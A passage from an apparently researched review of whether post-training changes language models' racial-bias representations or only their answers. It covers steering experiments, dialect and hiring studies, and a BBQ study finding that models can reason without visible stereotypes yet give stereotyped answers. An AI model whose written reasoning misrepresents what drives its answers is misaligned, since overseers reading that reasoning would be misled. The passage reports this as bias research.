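| The same words, clearly meaning colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.04 | −0.35 |

The post-trained model represents "black" in the word-list task the same way it represents the colour. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's training against racist answers takes effect only when it represents race, so it had no effect here. To test this, they inserted vectors from a phrase that was plainly about race. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the intervention worked best in the model's early layers. Karvonen and Marks had made hiring decisions fairer by *removing* information about race, so reducing bias can require adding that information in one task and removing it in another.

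This is the best evidence that post-training changes representations and not just answers, but the blank may have failed to draw out what the base model represented. Base models are poor at answering questions, and this one scored close to zero for everything, including names like DeShawn and words that clearly meant colours, which it is unlikely to represent alike. The insertion experiment shows that the post-trained model's representation of race affects its answers, but it doesn't show how much training changed that representation.

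The dialect studies support the opposite view, that post-training changes only what a model expresses. The models still showed the old associations when the prompt gave no sign that race was at issue. This is easier to explain if training had taught them to respond differently to certain topics than if it had removed the associations. But this view is probably too simple, because the bargaining games suggest that some knowledge of what people do becomes hard to recover even on request.

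Post-training probably leaves many associations in place and changes when they affect an answer. It makes a model's answers more equal when a prompt names a group, but has much less effect when only a dialect or an ambiguous word indicates the group. Bhargava and colleagues recorded only answers, so the evidence doesn't settle whether GPT-5.5 lacks a representation of discrimination in hiring or has one and doesn't use it.

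A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether its answers are biased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning and the answers of five open models on BBQ. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6, so a model could reason without any visible stereotype and still give the stereotyped answer. (Another language model judged which passages of reasoning were biased, and its mistakes would lower the correlation.) When the researchers put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers. The written reasoning can therefore influence the answer, even though it is an incomplete record of what produced it.
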